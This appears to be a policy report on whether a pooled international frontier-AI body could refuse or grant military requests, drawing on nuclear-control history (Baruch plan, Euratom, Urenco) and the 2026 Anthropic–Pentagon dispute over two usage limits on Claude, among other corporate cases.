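In 1946 the United States proposed that a single international body should own every dangerous step between the uranium mine and the atomic bomb. The proposal is the closest precedent for a pooled AI body with an exclusive mandate, because the nuclear body would have held the world's most advanced military knowledge while its members gave up the right to develop their own. The plan failed within a year. European governments later tried sharing nuclear technology more narrowly through Euratom, a treaty community for nuclear energy, and Urenco, a company that enriches uranium. In both, countries that had nuclear weapons or wanted them worked with countries that had given them up.

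### An authority that would own the dangerous parts

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study controls on atomic energy, and the committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants at first expected only to list the options, but after seven weeks *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

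The consultants had concluded that inspection alone could not work. A reactor that makes plutonium for power stations also makes it for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what the owner meant to do with it. Each government would suspect its rivals of cheating and be tempted to cheat first. They wanted to make the activity itself unlawful for anyone except the Authority. If a country opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for.

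The consultants classed four activities as dangerous: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making and extracting plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers and running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which they thought nobody could turn into a bomb without a major effort. They estimated that each kilowatt from these safer power stations would require about one more from the Authority's own plants, which would make the fuel, so an international monopoly would have produced roughly half of the world's nuclear electricity. The fuel was the plan's weak point because, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, denaturing of this kind is not technically possible, although experts believed in it at the time.

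The consultants argued that the Authority, though a peace organisation, should study bombs, because an agency that only policed others would soon know less than the people it was policing. The American enrichment plants of 1946 were hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but a better method might one day need much less space and power. The Authority had to find that method before anyone else did. It also had to lead research on explosives, because nobody knew what other materials might work in a bomb, a ban on finding out would be hard to enforce, and leaving the research to national laboratories would turn it into a race.

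The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil. American officials thought that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

The Authority would have known more about atomic weapons than any army, but no defence ministry could have asked it for one, because the completed system would not have allowed national bombs. The AI proposals copy the Authority's monopoly but do not require disarmament. MAGIC, for example, would outlaw rival training runs but has no rule on members' armed forces, so its staff would face military requests that the Authority would never have received.

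### Why Washington and Moscow could not agree

The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require it to stop at the start, and that the Authority would learn how to build a bomb only in the last stage. The committee thought even the early disclosures might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year weapons programme.

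Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's choice as American delegate, presented the official version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority's "sole and exclusive right" to research explosives. But he left more of the mining to private companies and added fast punishment for violators, with no veto for the Security Council's permanent members. Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet plan five days later.

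| Issue | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | Disposal once controls and penalties are working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Supervision | Inspectors and licences from the Authority | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Violators | International punishment without a veto | Punishment under national law; veto stays |

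The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. The United States was sending its soldiers home from Europe, and according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, it feared the Soviet army and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of its uranium before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned a great deal and then withdrawn.

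Soviet documents show that Moscow's position on inspection softened somewhat. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, and Stalin approved. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Molotov had already denounced Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, made forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

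In December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. They write that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and, like the Soviet side, was negotiating for propaganda. They also think the quarrel over the veto was probably pointless, because the only real punishment for a great power would have been war.

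This single case from the first months of the Cold War doesn't prove that an international monopoly is impossible, but it does show that such a body is much harder to set up once one state has a lead and another is trying to catch up. Later evidence is not encouraging either. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They still want governments to consider a monopoly for AI, because it would need less intrusive monitoring than a system that inspects every national project.

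### Euratom and the French bomb

Ten years later, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg negotiated a nuclear community of their own. France was far ahead of its partners and was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons. Its atomic energy commission at first feared having to give away its lead. Deschamps explains in *Euratom and France's military plans* that French officials then came to hope the other five would help pay for civilian nuclear work, so that France could spend more of its own money on the military programme.

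A shared body that never works on weapons still helps an army if it pays for civilian work that would otherwise compete with the defence budget for money, and its charter can do little to prevent this. A pooled AI laboratory with a rule against military work as strict as CERN's would still save its members money that they could spend on military AI.

West Germany objected. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and it saw no reason why France should escape controls that its partners accepted. German officials also expected France to claim military secrecy whenever it didn't want to share information, even as its partners indirectly supported its weapons research. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, suggested that members suspend weapons production for several years, but France interpreted even this very narrowly. The Wilson Center reports that Guy Mollet, who became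 prime minister in 1956, told the French negotiators that Euratom "will not be an obstacle" to a French decision to build the bomb. The Suez crisis that autumn, in which American pressure forced Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt, made the French more determined. In January 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer gave in, mainly to save the negotiations on the Common Market.

The treaty still contains this bargain. Under Article 77 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), inspectors check that nuclear materials go to the uses their owners have declared, which need not be peaceful. Article 84 bars them from inspecting material intended for defence once it enters special processing and after it goes into military stores. The Community formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that its inspectors supervise, but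 whoever lawfully holds the material may use it without limit. The Community's ownership therefore seems to have no practical effect once inspection ends.

Euratom's supply agency, which has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear materials, may not discriminate between buyers because of how they plan to use the materials. It can refuse only if the use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by a supplier outside the Community. This is nearly the opposite of a peaceful-purposes clause, because the agency cannot turn down a member's lawful weapons programme unless an outside supplier, such as an American or Canadian one, has forbidden military use of its own uranium. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* records that France had favoured a strong monopoly partly because it would guarantee everyone access without discrimination.

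Members also got a strong right to secrecy. If publishing a result of Euratom's own research could harm a member's defence interests, each government proposes a classification level and the strictest one applies. Only a unanimous vote can lower it. Other members can still use the information under security rules, but a single government can keep it from the public. If an AI body had the same rule, a single member could force it to withhold the software flaw in the earlier example from manufacturers outside its membership.

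### The enrichment plant that America undercut

France also wanted the six to build a plant that would separate uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the more common uranium-238. The enriched uranium could be used in power stations or, after more enrichment, in bombs. Deschamps, in *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, puts the estimated cost at about 50 billion francs and the construction time at five to seven years. In November 1955 experts from all six countries agreed that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium.

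In February 1956 President Eisenhower offered the six 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for research reactors and civilian power stations, at less than half the price the European plant would have charged. The United States required buyers to let it monitor how they used the material. By May 1957 only France wanted to start building the plant at once. The other five did not want to pay for a plant that would lose money, and they worried about political trouble if its uranium ended up in bombs.

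The condition attached to the American uranium suited the five, which got fuel without a share in the French bomb, but it did not suit France, which wanted independence for military reasons. Competition could similarly make a pooled AI body more military without any change to its charter. If American developers sold good models cheaply, members that mainly wanted civilian services would lose interest, leaving those with the strongest military motives.

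### The reactor in Greenwich

A dispute over a small British reactor brought Euratom's treatment of defence before the EU's highest court. The British Ministry of Defence ran Jason, a 10-kilowatt reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996 for training and for research on submarine propulsion. When Britain dismantled it, the European Commission asked for data on the radioactive waste. Article 37 of the Euratom treaty requires governments to supply such data so that the Commission can judge whether a disposal plan might contaminate another member state.

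The Commission argued that protection from radiation cannot depend on who owns the reactor. Britain, supported by France, replied that the whole Euratom treaty covered only civilian nuclear energy, according to InforMEA's *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2005). In April 2005 the Court ruled for Britain in Case C-61/03. It pointed to the treaty's preamble, which refers to the peaceful development of atomic energy. Its main argument, as InforMEA summarises it, was that the Euratom treaty contained no exceptions for national defence, although the same governments had written such exceptions into the Common Market treaty they signed on the same day. The judges concluded that the governments must have considered military activities outside the Euratom treaty altogether.

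The argument is open to challenge. The Euratom treaty does mention defence, in its rules on secrecy and inspection, and the negotiators who expressly exempted defence materials from inspection may have assumed that the other rules applied to defence. The Court's advocate general had advised it to rule against Britain, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, called the outcome a surprise. It also said the judges had left open another, more difficult legal route to the same information.

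The case matters for an AI body because it concerned waste rather than weapons. A safety duty that protected neighbouring countries did not apply because the reactor's owner was a navy. If an AI charter required members to report accidents with their copies of a model but did not mention the armed forces, a court could likewise decide that the duty did not cover military copies, which are probably the most worrying ones.

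### Urenco and the tritium problem

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany eventually built a joint enrichment business, Urenco, which grew out of the Treaty of Almelo they signed in March 1970. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company today, and two German utilities share the rest. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, power stations mostly need 3–5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level. Enriching it to reactor grade takes about two thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

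Under the Treaty of Almelo, Urenco may not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and the three partner governments may not use their cooperation to help a state without nuclear weapons acquire them. A committee of the three governments supervises this, and each has a veto. Britain already had nuclear weapons when it signed, so the treaty barred it from using Urenco for a service its own armed forces needed. It could accept this because it had other sources of material for its warheads.

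The rule did not stop the knowledge from getting out. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner and saw centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and led the enrichment programme that produced material for its bomb. The designs leaked through an employee, without any improper request from a member state.

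The hardest test of the peaceful-use limits came from the United States, which isn't a member. American warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Half of it decays about every 12 years, so the government has to keep replacing it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the power company Lilienthal ran in 1946, makes more by putting rods containing lithium into an ordinary reactor, where neutrons from the uranium fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium.

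The only large commercial enrichment plant now running in the United States belongs to Urenco. It opened in New Mexico in 2010 under a 1992 agreement in which the American government accepted peaceful-use conditions like those of Almelo. American officials have concluded that fuel from the plant is not available for making tritium. They look instead for "unobligated" uranium, meaning uranium with no foreign obligations on either the material or the technology that enriched it. The last large American plant that could supply it closed in 2013.

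The officials are arguably too strict, since the uranium the United States could buy from Urenco in New Mexico would never enter a warhead, and the reactor would also sell electricity to households. But the United States asks other countries to honour conditions on American uranium, which would be harder if it interpreted its own promises loosely. For now it dilutes highly enriched uranium left over from the Cold War, which should last into the 2040s. In September 2025 its nuclear weapons agency gave BWXT a contract worth about $1.5 billion to develop enrichment for defence with American centrifuges, and the United States was still paying to build that capacity in 2026.

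In the satellite cases, the United States mostly got its way. Here a peaceful-use promise has held against the US government, but conditions were favourable because the country had an old stockpile, decades to find a replacement and the money for one. A defence ministry that wanted AI help during a war would not have decades to find an alternative.

### Does civilian help leak into weapons?

The most famous example is India, which received a research reactor, later called CIRUS, from Canada in the 1950s and heavy water to run it from the United States. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label had some basis, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining. But Canada had warned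 India in advance that it would not accept this use, and it ended its nuclear cooperation after the test. The main exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and began to demand promises that explicitly ruled out nuclear explosions of every kind. CERN's founders had been similarly explicit about what they prohibited twenty years earlier.

One case cannot show whether such leaks are common. In 2014 the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow published a statistical study of technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy. The study covered aid from the early 1970s to about 2000 and separated help with the nuclear fuel cycle, such as work on uranium and reactor fuel, from help with medicine or farming. After accounting for other reasons states seek the bomb, they found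 that countries that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to have weapons programmes.

However, the help may not have caused the weapons programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to apply for training in handling uranium, so its application could be a sign that it already wanted one. Controlling for rivalry or wealth does not remove this problem, because researchers cannot observe intentions. Weapons programmes are also rare and secret, so the result depends on a few countries and could change if researchers misdated the start of one programme.

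Another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, argued in the journal *International Security* in 2017 that civilian nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons. They give a country useful skills, but they also bring in foreign inspectors and suppliers who may notice a secret weapons programme, and they leave the country with more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are compatible, because aid can make a bomb easier to build while the relationship makes it riskier to try. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the helper keeps watching. Canada, for example, gave India a reactor but had very little control over it afterwards.

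### What uranium has that a model lacks

The nuclear limits worked, as far as they did, because uranium is a physical material that can only be in one place at a time. Inspectors can weigh it, seal the container and check the amount against the owner's records. Accountants can label a given quantity "peaceful use only" and keep that label on it as the uranium moves from mine to reactor. They can also swap labels between two equal batches, since atoms of uranium-235 are interchangeable. Tritium production shows how far this system can reach, because a promise made by one government determines which fuel another may put in its own reactor.

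A model's answers have no such history. If an engineer uses a model from a pooled body to improve a valve, and the valve later goes into a missile, nothing in the design shows where the idea came from, because the engineer will have changed the answer, mixed it with other work and perhaps passed it on by word of mouth. Tracing is harder still because software and data are easy to copy and steal, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out. They also note that secrecy gives cyber weapons most of their value. Counting the shells in a depot leaves them as useful as before, but an inspector who examines a software attack closely enough to count it may spoil it. States would resist that kind of inspection more than they resist a visit to a uranium store.

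Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium because they are physical and scarce. A pooled body could count the chips in a member's data centre, much as inspectors count centrifuges, and then estimate how much a defence ministry could use its copy of the model. It still wouldn't know whether the ministry had used the model to plan hospital supplies or to choose targets.

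## What happens if the body says no?

EFAI has not opened yet, so no pooled frontier AI body has received a security request. The nearest evidence is what happened to companies that refused one. The best-documented case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic was willing to work for the armed forces and objected to only two uses, yet the Pentagon labelled it a risk to national security.

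### Two clauses in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means the use of weapons that attack without a person making the decision.

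Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once the company had supplied Claude, the model ran on systems that Anthropic could not access, so it could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a journalist.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts.

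Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written for. If so, the word "lawful" does not limit much. He said the military decides on military operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

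The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful operations. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two clauses would have ruled out little that it wanted to do, and the quarrel was mostly about who sets the rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. No commander wants to phone a software company during an operation, so this was a fair objection to that offer. It was a weaker objection to the limits themselves, which the Pentagon had accepted for nearly two years.

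Michael also distrusted the company after one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### The punishment

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence work first. The district judge, Rita Lin, later noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national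 security.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

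The ban also affected business outside the Pentagon's own contracts. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. It had an incentive to predict large losses because it was asking a court for protection, but the government offered no evidence against the forecast.

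### Two laws and two rulings

Breaking Defense (2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts ruled in opposite ways.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, Northern California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it stops working as it should (the majority's reading) |
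| Emergency request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Early December 2026 | Label set aside | Label in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to order a boycott by all military contractors. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its conduct also undermined its case. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government then began discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model useful in cyber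 defence. By April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. When it refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its September opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length, the majority held that the 2018 law covers a supplier that manipulates its product for honourable reasons as well as one that means harm. Anthropic may have no access to a deployed model, but it shapes each new version in training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version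 forever. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and malicious tampering, so she thought the word must mean something hostile and deceptive, not an open refusal to allow certain uses. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. That seems right, because the majority's reasoning would cover almost any developer that retrains its models and insists on a limit to their use.

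Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Joel Thayer defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses. That objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which both courts allow, but it does not justify driving away a supplier's civilian customers.

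On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. No decision was known in early December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors on unrelated work.

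### Google and Microsoft

Google's refusal to keep working on Project Maven began with its employees. The Pentagon had set up the project in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google was one of the contractors. In the spring of 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Palantir, an American data company, took on much of the work, and Maven grew into a command and targeting system that NATO also uses.

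Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. At the time, two of its senior executives described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. No government is known to have ordered the change. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as its first model.

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft employees had already been protesting for months against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft commissioned a review, and on 25 September it cut off some storage and AI services to the unit because the company's terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said the review used its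 own business records, not the customer's files. This is relevant to a pooled body because it suggests that a supplier can sometimes spot a forbidden use from billing and correspondence alone.

The review started late, though, and only after a press investigation. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the European data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft did not reverse its decision in the months that followed, and it kept its other business with Israel.

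### What a member state could do

A member state would have more ways to pressure a pooled body than the Pentagon had with Anthropic, because it would be both a customer and a part owner.

The simplest way for a government to respond to a refusal is to stop paying. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, admitted Palestine as a member. American law then required the United States to withhold its contribution, which was 22% of the budget. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes, but it did not reverse its decision, and the United States lost its vote two years later. A frontier developer would find it harder to hold out, because a laboratory that misses one large training run may no longer be at the frontier. Governments can also withhold computing time. EFAI will depend on time that its founders grant on national machines, and a founder could deny it that time by claiming that its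 machine was busy.

A member can also leave and build its own model. It would take its researchers, what they had learned, and perhaps a copy of the weights. Only a rich state could keep its own project at the frontier, so at most one or two members could credibly threaten to do this. In MacAskill's design, which has an American majority, an American departure would probably end the shared project.

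Governments that want to stay in the body can replace the official who refuses them. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants under a 1993 treaty. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the members to dismiss him mid-term, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. It accused him of bad management. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent inspectors there a year before the American invasion. In 2003 an international staff tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but his successor was already in office.

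Bustani's dismissal is probably the best warning for an AI body, because it required no change to the charter and no state had to leave. An AI body's charter could require a two-thirds vote and a stated reason for dismissal. The vote against Bustani would have met the two-thirds requirement, because abstentions do not usually count.

Members can also keep the director and the charter but reinterpret its terms, as ESA's and Inmarsat's members did with "peaceful purposes". Reinterpretation takes longer, but it is the hardest to undo because the body no longer has grounds to refuse the next request.

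The last option is compulsion, and the host state has most of the power to compel. France widened its requisition powers in 2023, and its government can now requisition people, goods and services to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the country's essential activities. Some orders are secret. Early in 2025 the press revealed that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies to disclose such orders. A host state could serve similar orders on a data centre, a cloud provider or an engineer.

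### What immunity protects

Treaty organisations guard against coercion by their host state with a headquarters agreement, a treaty between the two. These agreements usually make the premises inviolable, so police may enter only with the director's consent. They also protect archives from search and property from seizure, exempt the organisation from lawsuits in the host's courts, and bar the host from prosecuting staff for their official work. Such an agreement would make it unlawful for a host state to raid the server room for the model weights or to jail an engineer for refusing to copy them.

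The protection has gaps, and several matter more for an AI developer than for a physics laboratory. Immunity covers the organisation but seldom its suppliers, so if the body trains its models in a private company's data centre or on a national supercomputer, the host can give orders to the owner. Founders could close this gap by having the body own its machines on its own site, but that costs more and rules out using existing computers.

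Suppliers in other countries can also come under pressure. In February 2025 the United States, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court, imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The court is based in the Netherlands and has legal immunity there, but the Associated Press reported that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself. An AI body that buys American chips and software could face similar pressure from Washington, whether or not the United States was a member.

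Immunity belongs to the organisation, and its director can usually waive it. Members can therefore gain access to the servers without breaking the agreement by appointing a director who will waive immunity. Some host states also keep exceptions for themselves. Swiss headquarters agreements commonly preserve the government's right to take precautions for the security of Switzerland, which would be easier to apply to a frontier model than to a particle accelerator such as CERN's. An agreement doesn't prevent spying either, though it gives the body grounds for a legal complaint if it finds out.

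Anthropic could defend itself because it had rights under American law and courts that would hear it. A treaty body normally cannot sue a member in that member's courts for breaking the charter. Unless the charter provides for arbitration, the body's director can do little more than ask the other governments for support.

EFAI would have less protection than CERN, because the EU's rules give a consortium of its planned type legal personality and some of the tax privileges of an international body but do not make its offices inviolable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not take the same form in Europe. That may be true of the label and the boycott, but a French requisition order would be a different kind of dispute, and EFAI's founders have not yet published how they would handle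 one.

### Does the work simply move elsewhere?

The company cases mostly support the view that refusal only moves the work elsewhere. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day that Anthropic lost its place. Palantir took over from Google, and Unit 8200 moved its recordings before Microsoft had finished its review. In each case the customer lost a supplier but kept the capability, or at least had a replacement in view.

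The replacement may also accept weaker limits. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was criticizing a rival during a dispute, so his opinion is weak evidence. A broader worry is that a supplier who leaves has no further say in how the work is done, though it may not have much say if it stays. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its only influence was two sentences in a contract.

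Refusal can still delay the customer. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, even though Hegseth had said that other suppliers were available. The government's interest in Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, is better evidence that suppliers are not interchangeable. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable risk in March, but White House officials were discussing Mythos with the company in April, presumably because the government could not get an equivalent elsewhere. The delay is longest when few others can do the work, as the American search for uranium without peaceful-use conditions shows. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen suppliers, and hostile or distrusted governments control some of them.

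A refusal can also limit the scale of military work. After Google left Maven, it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019, cancelled that contract in 2021, and in December 2022 awarded its replacement to Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. A refusal therefore has little effect on scale for a large country with a strong technology industry. If a small member of a pooled body has no such industry, a refusal might end the project or make the government buy an older or weaker model.

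The effect on legitimacy is harder to measure but probably real. Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to state publicly that it did not want mass surveillance of Americans, and critics can now hold it to that. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers, none of whom would have become involved in a private dispute over contract terms.

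A pooled body's refusal could carry more weight than a company's. Hegseth's main argument was that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces may do, which would not apply to a board of government representatives. A defence minister would instead argue that foreign governments should not have a veto over the country's defence, and many voters would find that more persuasive. The body would also need to refuse publicly. Many security requests would be secret, and if the body refused one privately and the government then quietly bought what it wanted elsewhere, the refusal would have no effect on legitimacy.

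### If there is nowhere else to go

Under MAGIC's exclusive mandate, the military could not take a refused request to another developer, and the body could not refuse on the assumption that another developer would accept. A refusal would therefore stop the work. That is the main thing opponents of military AI would want from such a body, and no company has ever been able to offer it.

Being the only supplier would also make the pressure on the body much worse. Hegseth could drop Anthropic because he had other suppliers. If he had had none, the obvious choice would have been to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. A government that depended on a pooled body would try to use the director, the charter or the data centre on its territory to force the body to comply. If that failed, it could leave the treaty and start training its own models, and the other members would then have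 to decide whether to keep observing a ban that one of them had dropped. Each time the body refused a powerful member, it would therefore risk losing its control over dangerous AI development.

If a non-member attacked a member that had accepted the body's refusal, that member would have a real grievance. It gave up its national developers on the understanding that the shared one would serve its needs, and its enemy never agreed to give up its own. The other members might have to offer military help in exchange, which is a much larger commitment than running a laboratory.

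Designs that allow smaller or slower development elsewhere, like MacAskill's and Belfield's, reduce this danger. If the body turned down a ministry, the ministry could do the work itself with a weaker model. The work would be worse and take longer, but the ministry would have less reason to break up the organisation. This alternative weakens the refusal by the same amount, because a model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough for most intelligence analysis and staff work.

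## What happens if the body says yes?

Agreeing to a security request avoids the disputes over money, directors and servers that a refusal can start, but it causes problems later. Older organisations have already faced some of these problems. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq accepted help from American intelligence and lost much of their credibility. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, gave data to the US Treasury but kept its customers. Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of spying for Israel, without published proof so far, and keeps the agency's inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025.

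### Inspectors with radio scanners

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying their salaries, so an inspector could be both a UN official and an employee of their own government.

The inspectors needed intelligence because Iraq was hiding weapons from them. They learned that the units hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and that these units used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, proposed that Israeli intelligence supply scanners for inspectors to carry. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996. In early 1997 he warned members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might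 also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein.

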